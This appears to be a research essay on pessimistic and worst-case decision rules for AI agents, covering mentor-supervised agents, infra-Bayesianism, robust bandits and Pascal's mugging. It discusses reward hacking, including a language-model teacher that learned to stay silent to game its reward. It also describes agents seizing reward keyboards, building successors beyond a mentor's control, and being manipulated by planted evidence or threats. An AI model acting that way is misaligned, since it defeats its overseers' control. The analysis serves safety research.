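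Now suppose the agent sees evidence that is r times as probable under B as under A or C. The weight of A falls to 0.90/(0.93 + 0.07r), which reaches 0.85 when r is about 1.84. The agent then has to add B to its hypothesis set, so the lowest value of the new action drops from 0.9 to 0.2 and the agent goes back to the old one. For the expected-value maximiser, the same evidence lowers the value of the new action only from 0.824 to 0.789. It goes back to the old action only when r exceeds 9.

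A likelihood ratio of 1.84 is weak evidence. For example, a report has about this ratio if someone would make it half the time when B is true and 27 per cent of the time when B is false. Even after this report, the agent gives B a weight of only about 12 per cent. An interested party whom the agent did not suspect could reverse its decision by planting one such report.

The agent is this sensitive because its hypothesis set was close to changing. Other pessimism levels give quite different results:

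| β | Likelihood ratio for B at which the agent gives up the new action |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12.4 |
| 0.70 | 5.1 |
| 0.85 | 1.84 |
| 0.89 | 1.16 |
| 0.90 or higher | refuses from the start |

At β = 0.50 the pessimist is harder to scare than the expected-value maximiser, because it ignores B until B is almost as probable as A. From β = 0.90 upwards, the agent already refuses the new action, so bad news about it makes no difference, but good news might. At β = 0.95 the agent accepts the new action once evidence favours A over both rivals by a ratio of about 2.1, so someone who wanted it to take a risk could plant reassuring evidence as easily as alarming evidence. At β = 0.9999995, the ratio would have to be about 222,000. An agent that pessimistic would be hard to manipulate with either kind of report, but it would pass up nearly every opportunity that carried a conceivable risk.

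A mentor would make the reversal less harmful. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would take the new action, and that it draws its random margin evenly from between 0 and 2. Just after the switch, it has an 85 per cent chance of drawing model A, under which the mentor would earn 0.9 and the agent 0.6. The margin is smaller than that gap of 0.3 in 15 per cent of cases, so the agent asks for help with a probability of about 13 per cent at each step. After a false report, it might then miss only a few steps of the better action. This works only if the mentor doesn't believe the report too.

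### Is a safe pessimist any use?

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, an AI Alignment Forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) wrote that he didn't know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism high enough to make it safe. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the work in a comment on the post, liked the idea of making AI systems averse to risk in new situations. But he doubted that a method with no information about human values could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. He also worried that a very pessimistic agent might always defer to its mentor. It can't defer forever if the paper's assumptions hold, because the chance of asking the mentor falls to zero for every β below 1. But the theorem sets no time limit, so the agent might defer for longer than anyone would wait.

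Cohen and Hutter argue only informally that the pessimistic agent would be useful. With β = 0.99, it should be able to act on any pattern that it is more than 99 per cent sure is real, and they suspect that people overlook many such patterns. That seems plausible, but the safety theorem may require a β far closer to 1, and the argument is much weaker if the agent can accept only one chance in two million that a pattern isn't real.

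Moderate pessimism might still prevent one important failure. Suppose an operator enters the agent's rewards at a keyboard. The agent might consider two hypotheses: that its reward depends on the operator's satisfaction, or that it depends only on which keys someone presses. An expected-value maximiser could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimist that takes both hypotheses seriously would expect seizing the keyboard to earn little in the worst case, because it would displease the operator. Cohen thinks this would require a much lower β than the theorem requires. He and Hutter offer the argument only as motivation and have not proved it.

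### Later designs

Cohen's later paper with Hutter and Nanda, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), keeps the mentor but applies pessimism to an agent that only imitates a human demonstrator. The imitator considers several models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, while another gives left 0.4 and right 0.6. The imitator then goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.3. Disagreement between the models therefore leads it to ask for help, without it having to imagine a disaster.

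A small simulation tested this with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,000 of which brought a request, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The simulation was simple enough for the imitator to consider all of the roughly half a million possible demonstrators, which would be impossible in most real tasks.

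A lack of pessimism can also leave a system open to exploitation. Developers often train a language model to earn reward while penalizing it for straying too far from a model that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proved that this penalty can fail when the imitator is an ordinary Bayesian one. For every model of the demonstrator, their proof constructs a second model that behaves identically until some new event and then acts only to earn reward. Past demonstrations can't rule out the second model, so the imitator assigns it some probability. A reward-seeking system can therefore wait for the new event and then behave as the second model would, with little penalty.

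Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar weakness in a real language model, Mixtral, which they trained to play a teacher. The reward was higher when a simulated student's replies sounded more positive, and an empty reply counted as neutral. Under the looser of two limits on how far it could stray from the original model, the teacher learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher 89 per cent of the time. The researchers propose using the pessimistic imitator as the reference instead of the original model, but they could not test this because nobody knew how to build a practical version.

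Weighting hypotheses by plausibility can also limit the influence of a frightening one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that blocks actions too likely to cause harm. For each action, the guardrail multiplies each model's weight by the probability of harm that model predicts, then uses the prediction of the model with the highest product. Suppose models A, B and C have their original weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and predict a 1, 50 and 100 per cent chance of harm. The products are 0.009, 0.035 and 0.030, so the guardrail uses B's figure of 50 per cent. Averaging would give about 7 per cent, while a worst-case planner that admitted all three models would assume certain harm. With enough independent observations, the guardrail's figure is at least as high as the true risk, provided that the true model had some weight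 at the start.

The newest design, described in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), maximises expected reward instead of planning for the worst case. The agent believes that rewards could fall as low as −L, although the real ones never go below 0. Once it is used to rewards near the top of this range, it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1. If L is 999, a 0.2 per cent chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger this. An expected-value planner can therefore be as wary of new things as a worst-case planner.

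Ebtekar and Cohen criticise the 2020 agent for being more complicated, for competing with only one mentor and for having no known rate of learning. They also prove a tighter safety result. If L is large enough for a given event, the agent's planning will never cause that event before a mentor has. If L is a thousand times the size needed, the event must have happened at least 36 times before the agent's planning will cause it.

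The new agent provably relies on its mentors less and less, but this can take a very long time. To explore, the agent hands control to a mentor at random intervals, following a fixed schedule. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, which sets how much the agent cares about later rewards, this schedule puts the mentors in control about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step and about a quarter of the time around the billionth.

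Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other problems with their agent. Like AIXI, it requires more computation than any machine could perform. It can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve results beyond its mentors' abilities. It might also build a successor that lacks the imagined loss, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

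## Infra-Bayesian agents: assuming the worst only about what cannot be known

Cohen and Hutter's guarantees hold only if the true world is on the agent's list of world-models. No real machine can count on that, because the world contains the machine itself and other things at least as complicated. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism for agents in this position. Each hypothesis describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. The agent assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, but it assigns ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses themselves. Such an agent can take a frightening possibility seriously without letting it govern every choice, though much depends on whether the designer makes that possibility a separate hypothesis or one of the things a hypothesis leaves open.

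### Hypotheses with gaps

On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained the idea using the example of an infinite sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0. This hypothesis doesn't restrict the odd-numbered bits, which might follow a pattern that no computer could work out. Formally, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0.

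A Bayesian agent that instead averages over everything the odd bits might do still ends up with a single distribution, which gives each odd bit a definite probability. The agent can use only distributions simple enough for it to compute. Kosoy argues that it is therefore wrongly certain that the whole world is that simple. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only some features of the world to be simple.

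The agent has several hypotheses, C₁, C₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. It values a policy at

Σ wᵢ · (min over P in Cᵢ of E_P[u])

and picks the policy with the highest value. If every hypothesis contains a single distribution, this is ordinary expected utility. If there is only one hypothesis, it is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule. Cohen and Hutter's pessimist uses its weights only to decide which models to admit, whereas here the weights also count in the final choice.

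Kosoy points out that the agent could also merge its hypotheses into one large set, containing every weighted average that takes one distribution from each hypothesis. The rule is then maxmin over the merged set. But a hypothesis with 5 per cent of the weight makes up 5 per cent of every distribution in that set, so the imagined adversary can choose the worst distribution within each hypothesis but can't give any hypothesis more weight.

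### Why the agent must remember what it might have earned

Learning from evidence is harder with sets of distributions than with single ones. Suppose one hypothesis contains two distributions, A and B, and the agent assigns no probabilities to them. It then sees evidence that had a probability of 0.5 under A and 0.01 under B, which should count heavily against B. The agent must then choose between two actions. The first is worth 0.9 under A and 0.2 under B, and the second is worth 0.3 under A and 0.8 under B.

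If the agent updates A and B separately by Bayes' rule and then takes the worst case, the second action wins by 0.3 to 0.2, but this ignores that the evidence was 50 times as probable under A. Correcting for this by multiplying each value by the probability of the evidence under that distribution makes the problem worse, because stronger evidence against B shrinks B's values further and makes B more likely to supply the worst case. Here the values under B shrink to 0.002 and 0.008, while those under A shrink only to 0.45 and 0.15, so B supplies the worst case for both actions.

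The values under B look tiny because, if B is true, the agent would almost certainly have seen something else, and whatever it would have earned in that case has dropped out of the sum. Kosoy and Appel put it back. In the notation of Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, the agent's lower expectation is

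min over (λμ, b) of λ·E_μ[f] + b.

Here μ is a probability distribution over what may happen, f gives the return for each course of events, and E_μ[f] is the average return under μ. The scale λ shows how probable the evidence so far was under the distribution. The offset b is the return the agent would have earned in the cases the evidence has ruled out, multiplied by the probability of those cases. Before any evidence arrives, λ is 1 and b is 0 for an ordinary set of distributions.

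Suppose that, whether A or B is true, the agent would have earned 0.5 if the evidence had turned out differently. The offset is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for A and 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 for B.

| Method of updating | Lowest value of first action | Lowest value of second action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update A and B separately | 0.2 | 0.3 | second |
| Rescale without an offset | 0.002 | 0.008 | second |
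| Rescale and add the offset | 0.497 | 0.400 | first |

With the offset, each total equals the value of the whole plan before the evidence arrived. The agent therefore ranks its actions as it would have in advance, a property known as dynamic consistency. It then shifts and rescales the totals so that a return of 0 again has value 0 and a return of 1 has value 1, which doesn't change the ranking.

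The offset keeps the agent sticking to its plan, but it doesn't always stop B from determining the agent's choice. If the agent would have earned only 0.2 in the other case, the lowest values become 0.200 and 0.206, and the agent again chooses the second action. Kosoy acknowledged on AXRP that the update depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done had events gone differently. Two agents with the same beliefs and evidence may therefore react differently because they would have earned different amounts in the other case.

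None of this happens if A and B are separate hypotheses with equal weights. Bayes' rule then cuts B's weight from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent, and the first action wins by about 0.89 to 0.31. So how well evidence can reduce the agent's pessimism depends partly on whether its designer put a bad possibility inside a hypothesis or made it a separate one.

One reader of Kosoy and Appel's work asked why an agent should defer to its earlier plans. The reply was that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, and that the theory measures an agent's success from the standpoint of its starting beliefs, so a successful agent has to stay consistent with them. The reply allowed for exceptions, such as when an earlier self has reason to trust its later self's judgement more than its own.

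### The meteor and the tearful goodbyes

In an online discussion of the framework, a reader imagined an agent playing a gambling game while a meteor might crash through the ceiling and kill it at any moment. The reader wanted the agent to ignore the meteor and concentrate on the game. A defender of the framework replied that the agent would do so if it gave 95 per cent of its weight to the game proceeding as normal and 5 per cent to the hypothesis that anything could happen. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is death whatever the agent does, so the hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every action and doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. A hypothesis that a meteor of bliss will make everything wonderful wouldn't affect the choice either, for the same reason.

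The reader objected that some actions, such as saying goodbye to loved ones, keep a little value even when death is near, so a maximin agent would spend much of its time on "tearful goodbyes". The defender agreed that this would happen if the agent had no estimate of the meteor's probability. It would not happen if the agent assigned ordinary probabilities to two hypotheses, one that left the meteor's probability open and one that made the meteor very unlikely.

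Some illustrative values show how much this matters:

| | Normal world | Doom | 5% weight on doom | Pure worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 0.8 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Goodbyes | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.05 |

With doom at 5 per cent, gambling is much the better choice. An agent that considers only the worst case gives up a possible 0.8 to protect 0.05. The first agent may still take precautions if it loses little by doing so. If phoning its parents lost it 0.001 in the normal world and was worth 0.04 under doom, the call would raise the value of gambling from 0.76 to about 0.761.

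The first agent also needs strong evidence before it changes its behaviour. It switches to goodbyes only when doom has more than about 93 per cent of the weight. If each hypothesis gives a definite probability to hearing a warning, then for a warning to cause this switch, it would have to be 266 times as probable under doom as in the normal world. A ratio of 1.84 was enough to reverse a decision in the earlier example of Cohen and Hutter's planning rule without its mentor.

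The same distinction applies to a more extreme worry. A critic imagined an agent that understood most of physics except for one type of particle. If someone processed data about that particle on an insecure computer, the critic argued, the agent would assume that a hostile superintelligence was now running on it, and might blow up the laboratory. The reply was that an infra-Bayesian agent starts with a prior over hypotheses, rather than assuming the worst about whatever it has yet to learn. If the data is harmless under some of those hypotheses, destroying the laboratory would be a large loss under them.

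Another reader feared that the agent would burn off energy so that an imagined enemy couldn't use it. A defender worked out that the agent acts normally when the precaution would lose more return under the normal hypothesis than it would save under the frightening one, after each amount is multiplied by its hypothesis's weight. In the meteor example, where the precaution is saying goodbye, these products are 0.665 and 0.0025. Returns in the theory range from 0 to 1, so no hypothesis can shift this comparison by more than its weight.

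A bad prior can still make the agent behave strangely. If most of its hypotheses have the form "follow this exact sequence of actions or lose everything", it will follow whichever sequence has the most weight. The defender conceded that AIXI has the same weakness, which Leike and Hutter had exploited with their dogmatic prior. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore still needs sensible probabilities. Its choice in the meteor example depends mostly on the 5 per cent figure, which the theory doesn't supply.

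### Why the worst case?

Rohin Shah considered the framework significant progress but saw nothing in it that required planning for the worst case. He suspected that best-case planning would give the same results if Kosoy and Appel adjusted the rest of the theory to match. He thought risk aversion was a weak justification, because people who dislike risk don't literally plan for the worst, and none of the results he had seen depended on risk aversion.

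Kosoy answered that planning for the worst case provides a guarantee. Suppose the agent's hypotheses are learnable, which means roughly that it can find out which ones hold without ruining its prospects. If the true environment satisfies one of them, a sufficiently patient agent will earn at least as much, on average, as it would in the worst case that hypothesis allows. Planning for the best case provides no comparable guarantee. She also mentioned an unpublished theorem that almost any guarantee a designer might want can take this form.

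Shah was still unsure how the agent's sets were supposed to reflect reality. He imagined a sequence in which a fair coin produces the even bits and another agent produces the odd ones. Someone who suspects that the other agent slightly favours 1 might make a small bet on it, but a worst-case planner with no probabilities for the odd bits would never bet. He was told that the agent should also have a hypothesis on which some odd bits are predictable, so that it would bet occasionally and stop if it kept losing.

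Kosoy's answer seems to justify taking the minimum within a hypothesis, because a guarantee that must hold for every member of a set can be no better than the outcome for the worst member. As with Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the designer still has to decide how many possibilities each set should include.

### Learning what an adversary can do

A guarantee that holds only in the limit is of little use if learning takes too long. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studied the speed of learning in a simple setting. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses among options called "arms". In Kosoy's version, each arm has a set of probability distributions, and in every round an adversary picks one from the chosen arm's set to generate the outcome. The learner doesn't know these sets, only a class of hypotheses about them.

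The learner is compared with V*, the best worst-case value per round available to someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will pick. Regret over T rounds is T·V* minus the learner's expected total reward. This standard is lenient because the learner doesn't have to match the arm that turns out best against the adversary's actual choices.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) identifies a class of these problems that a computer can learn efficiently. Regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so playing 100 times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round to about a tenth. The paper also proves that several small generalisations of the class are NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for them unless P equals NP. Even for bandits, then, a designer can't leave arbitrary parts of the environment unspecified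 and still expect the agent to learn quickly.

The same paper describes a slower learner that is easier to follow and far from paranoid. It keeps a guess, very small at first, about which average outcomes the adversary can produce with each arm. If the guess includes no outcomes for some arm, the learner tries that arm. Otherwise it plays the arm with the highest worst-case reward under the guess. It plays each chosen arm many times in a row, averages the outcomes, and enlarges the guess if the average falls outside it.

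The learner is pessimistic about what it believes the adversary can do, but it assumes the adversary has almost no powers that the learner hasn't yet seen. Cohen and Hutter's agent instead avoids whatever has never happened. They differ because they were designed for different purposes. A bad round in a bandit problem has no lasting effects, so trying an unfamiliar arm is a reasonable way to learn. Kosoy noted on AXRP that learning guarantees usually assume the agent can't do itself irreversible harm, which is the danger Cohen and Hutter's agent was built to avoid.

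### A working agent

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. Their program represents an infinite set of distributions by storing only the set's corner points, since one of these always gives the lowest value. The update never creates new corners, so the program only has to update the ones it has. As a check, they gave the agent a single corner containing the same hypotheses as an ordinary Bayesian agent, and the two behaved identically in four bandit problems.

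The first test of worst-case planning used two arms that each gave a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a reward could change at every step, but stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. Choosing the second arm could lose at most 0.3 per pull on average compared with the first, while choosing the first could lose up to 0.5 compared with the second. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and some of these agents chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the allowed range would also have chosen the second arm. The experiment is therefore better evidence against overconfident priors than against Bayesian agents in general.

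The agent in this test would keep to the second arm even if the first repeatedly paid more. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payments once the agent switched. An agent that held only this hypothesis would be hard to lure with planted evidence, but it would also ignore honest evidence. A second hypothesis, that the chances stay fixed, would give it a reason to learn from past payments.

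The second test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor guesses the agent's choice before the agent makes it. One box always contains $1. A second box contains $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the second box alone or both boxes. If the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, taking only the second box earns $8 on average and taking both earns $3. Taking only the second box is better whenever the accuracy is above 55 per cent, and in simulations the agent consistently made the better choice. Causal decision theory, a standard philosophical account, recommends taking both boxes because the choice can't affect what they already contain.

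This result has little to do with pessimism, because the agent knew the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depended on its own policy. In Kosoy and Appel's more general treatment, the hypothesis does not specify the prediction, and the agent imagines an infinite reward if the prediction is wrong. A wrong prediction is then never the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictor will be right. Shah asked whether a best-case planner that imagined an infinite penalty instead would behave the same way, and Kosoy agreed that it would.

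The third test shows what worst-case planning can cost. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also carried a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had probabilities for which arm was better but none for whether the world was risky. Here are its results beside those of Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward:

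| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here is the expected shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world. When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, it did much worse than the Bayesian. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so the agent's median regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 wrong pulls, while the Bayesian typically made one. The infra-Bayesian agent learned which arm gave the higher reward and then avoided it, because in a risky world that arm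 would have the trap. The Bayesian suffered catastrophes in 1.5 per cent of runs, but at a loss of 1,000 each, they averaged only about 15 per run.

These are small problems with few hypotheses, a limited number of outcomes and no lasting consequences from one step to the next. Aryal and colleagues have not yet extended the agent to decisions that span several steps, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

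Refusing to put a probability on risky worlds also left the agent in the same position as the gambler with no probability for the meteor. The agent could have used a probability and still been cautious. The regret figures imply that the trapped arm caused a catastrophe about once in 100 pulls. At that rate, an expected-value planner that knew which arm gave the higher reward would avoid that arm once the planner gave risky worlds more than a 4 per cent chance.

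## Threats of enormous harm from someone who is probably lying

The frightening hypotheses in the last two designs came from the agent's own list, whereas a threat comes from someone who profits if the agent takes it seriously. In the extreme case, called Pascal's mugging, that person has no visible means of carrying out the threat. Agents that maximize expected utility can fall for this. Planning for the worst case instead makes an agent easier to frighten with threats but harder to tempt with promised rewards. Whether such an agent pays the mugger depends largely on whether it also considers that paying might be just as dangerous as refusing.

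### The mugger's arithmetic

The puzzle got its name from *Pascal's Mugging*, a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007). In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are shorthand for writing very large numbers. With two arrows, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion. With three, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

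Yudkowsky imagined an AI that uses a formal version of Occam's razor, in which hypotheses that take a longer computer program to describe are less probable. A very short program can describe 3^^^^3, so putting that number into the threat makes it only slightly less probable but raises the threatened harm beyond anything else the AI could care about. Most people would dismiss the threat, but an AI would do so only if something in its code led it to, and Yudkowsky admitted he couldn't say what that should be.

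*Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), features a mugger who makes a promise instead of a threat. He has forgotten his gun, so he offers his victim, Pascal, 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, and he counts twice as many happy days as twice as good, without limit. He thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magical powers and will keep his word. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

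An agent can have this problem without meeting a mugger. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and whose utility depends on what it perceives. The paper proves that if the agent's utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. The proof uses a series of environments that fit everything the agent has seen. Their utilities outgrow any computable function, but their probabilities can't shrink that fast because the paper assumes a computable lower bound on them. Infinitely many terms in the expected utility sum are therefore at least 1. The same argument works for unlimited losses. In either case, the agent can no longer rank its options, like Whittle's controller after its neurotic breakdown.

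### What worst-case planning adds

Suppose a stranger demands 10 and threatens a loss of 1,000,000, measured in the same units. The agent's best estimate is that refusing has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing the loss, and it assumes for now that paying would prevent it. Refusing then has an expected loss of 0.1, compared with 10 for paying, so an expected-utility planner refuses.

A worst-case planner might have the same best estimate but admit probabilities of up to 1 in 10,000 into its hypothesis set. Under the maxmin rule, refusing has a worst-case expected loss of 100, so this planner pays the 10. (An infra-Bayesian agent would refuse if it treated the threat as a separate hypothesis with a weight of 1 in 10 million.)

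The worst-case planner pays whenever the demand is less than the threatened loss multiplied by the highest probability in its set. Here that probability is 1,000 times the best estimate, so the mugger can get his 10 by threatening a loss of just over 100,000. The expected-utility planner would pay only if he threatened more than 100 million.

This difference matters mainly when something limits how much harm the agent will believe in or care about. Otherwise, the mugger can simply add three zeros to the harm he threatens.

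### Why threats work better than promises

A worst-case planner judges a threat by the highest probability in its set and a promise by the lowest. Suppose the probabilities in the set range from zero to 1 in 10,000, and the best estimate is still 1 in 10 million. The table shows the value of paying for each planner, before subtracting the cost of 10.

| The stranger's claim | Expected-utility planner | Worst-case planner |
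|---|---|---|
| Threatened loss of 1 million | 0.1, refuses | 100, pays |
| Promised gain of 1 million | 0.1, refuses | 0, refuses |
| Threatened loss of 1 billion | 100, pays | 100,000, pays |
| Promised gain of 1 billion | 100, pays | 0, refuses |

The expected-utility planner treats threats and promises of the same size alike. The worst-case planner turns down every promise, as Ellsberg's player refused the bet on black however large the prize. In Bostrom's story, it would keep its wallet if its set of probabilities included at least one below one in 1,000 quadrillion.

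This protection depends on how low the probabilities in the set go. Neiva, in *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, argues that a rational person's range of probabilities for God's existence may not include zero. If the same were true of the probability that a mugger will keep his promise, a large enough promise would work on the worst-case planner too. If the lowest probability were one in a trillion, the stranger would have to promise more than 10 trillion to get his 10.

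The stranger can't make his promise work as a threat by calling it a threat to withhold a prize. The rule compares outcomes, and an agent that never expected the prize loses nothing by not getting it. But someone who wants to exploit a worst-case planner would do better to invent a danger than an opportunity, and the planner may reject an honest person's risky but excellent offer.

### Limiting the stakes

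The simplest reply to the mugger is to put a limit on utility, so that no outcome is worse than some fixed amount. De Blanc suggested this, and according to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), many decision theorists have concluded that unbounded utilities are irrational. Others keep unbounded utilities and rank options without giving each a numerical expected value.

A limit on losses helps the expected-utility planner much more than the worst-case planner. If no loss can exceed 1,000,000, an expected-utility planner that gives the threat one chance in 10 million will give up at most 0.1 to avert it. The worst-case planner in the example will still give up as much as 100. If its set includes the hypothesis that the stranger is certainly telling the truth, it will give up almost the whole million. A designer who relies on a limit for a worst-case planner therefore also has to exclude hypotheses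 that give the threat a high probability.

The limit is also hard to set. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern.net, points out that a high limit leaves the agent vulnerable to muggers, while an agent that reaches a low one has no reason to do anything more. A limit on losses causes a similar problem. An agent that counts a million deaths as the worst possible outcome would have no reason to prevent a billion deaths instead of a million.

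### Doubting bigger claims more

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that very few people can ever decide the fate of enormous numbers of others. The more people a stranger claims he can hurt, the less likely the claim should seem. If the probability falls in proportion to the size of the claim, the expected loss stays the same. In the example, it is 0.1 whether the stranger threatens a loss of a million or a trillion, so the expected-utility planner always refuses.

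For a worst-case planner, every probability in the hypothesis set has to fall in this way. If only the best estimate falls and the highest probability in the set stays at 1 in 10,000, the planner is no better protected than before. If the highest probability also falls but always stays 1,000 times the best estimate, the worst-case loss remains at 100, so the planner still pays the 10. However, the stranger can't get more by exaggerating further.

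*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that this way of assigning probabilities makes people too pessimistic about real problems. Stopping global warming could affect trillions of future people, so the rule would give humanity perhaps one chance in a trillion of doing anything about it. The essay also considers probabilities that fall faster than the claimed stakes grow. An agent using them might accept a long series of penny-sized deals but refuse a single deal worth the same total.

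*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue. In this version, Pascal assigns the mugger's offer a probability that falls in proportion to the number of days of bliss promised. The mugger replies that, if he were going to offer x days, 2^x of his colleagues would silently be making the same offer. Pascal's expected gain becomes infinite again, even after he divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the story sounds crazy. He can escape by choosing a probability formula that falls exponentially, but the mugger points out that Pascal's only reason for choosing it is to keep his wallet.

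### Ignoring very small probabilities

The agent could instead treat every probability below some threshold as zero. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 would make the expected-utility planner ignore the threat. It would not help the worst-case planner, whose highest probability for the threat is 1 in 10,000. Raising the threshold to 1 in 1,000 would protect that planner from this mugger but would also make it ignore many real dangers. An agent that took a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster on each of 10,000 tasks would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

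*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* shows how someone could exploit a person who ignores risks below a certain threshold. Suppose a man treats any chance of 1 in 20 or less as zero. A friend offers to roll a twenty-sided die, paying him a penny on any number from 1 to 19 and taking everything he owns on a 20. The man sees no risk and agrees to play as often as the friend likes. Hiller and Hasan's mugger adds that anyone can divide a large risk into tiny ones. He might knock Pascal out, for example, but the chance that he does so at any particular instant is negligible.

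Cohen and Hutter's agent also has a threshold, because it leaves out the least probable world-models. But it ignores how probable the remaining models are relative to each other. A mugger's story therefore counts in full if it is just probable enough to be included, and has no effect if it is slightly less probable.

### The possibility that paying is what brings the harm

Hiller and Hasan's own solution resembles an old objection to Pascal's wager, that there may be other gods who punish believers in the first one. A stranger in their dialogue asks Pascal to imagine someone else in the alley who will give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he turned the mugger down. Pascal has no more reason to believe in the mugger's magic than in this other person's reward. For every remote reward that depends on paying, there is an equally likely one that depends on refusing, so he can ignore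 both.

The same reply works against threats. An unseen being might inflict the loss of 1,000,000 if the agent pays. The table shows how the worst-case planner's choice changes as it considers higher probabilities for this mirror threat, while its highest probability for the original threat stays at 1 in 10,000.

| Highest probability that paying brings the loss | Worst case if it refuses | Worst case if it pays | Choice |
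|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −10 | pay |
| 5 in 100,000 | −100 | −60 | pay |
| 9 in 100,000 | −100 | −100 | either |
| 10 in 100,000 | −100 | −110 | refuse |

If the agent takes both threats equally seriously, it could lose 1,000,000 by refusing and 1,000,010 by paying, so even a planner that compares only the worst outcomes would refuse.

But the two probabilities have to match closely. If the threatened loss rises to a billion, a difference of more than 1 in 100 million between them is enough to make the agent pay. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that an AI that calculated both probabilities would be unlikely to find them exactly equal, and that with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, the slightest difference would decide what it did. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason to put a higher value on one group of remote possibilities than on the other.

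The probabilities may be easier to match in a worst-case planner. Its designer could set one maximum probability for all claims that lack independent support, and the threat and its mirror would then cancel exactly. In an expected-utility planner, they cancel exactly only if the planner's estimates of the two probabilities are equal.

The stranger's threat might still be evidence that refusing is more dangerous than paying. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that people do what they say more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan reply that the request for money is evidence against the stranger's powers, because someone with such powers would have little need for money. Suppose a being with magical powers would make this demand once in a million encounters, and an ordinary person once in 10,000. Hearing the demand should then make the powers about 100 times less likely, but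 the stranger can offset that by threatening a harm 100 times larger. Hiller and Hasan's argument is more convincing as a reason not to treat the threat as evidence that paying is safer than refusing.

This reply doesn't stop an agent from paying a real extortionist. A kidnapper who sends a photograph of the victim gives evidence that refusing is dangerous, and there is no similar evidence that paying is. The agent might then put the risk from refusing as high as 50 per cent while leaving the risk from paying at 1 in 10,000.

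To resist such a threat, the agent has to consider the opposite possibility too. Hiller and Hasan say the mugger's trick is to draw attention to one remote possibility and away from its opposite. If an agent added hypotheses to its set only when someone mentioned them, it would consider the threat alone, and anyone could control it by making up a threat. One remedy would be to make the agent add the opposite hypothesis whenever it hears an unsupported threat.

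### What a known payer can expect

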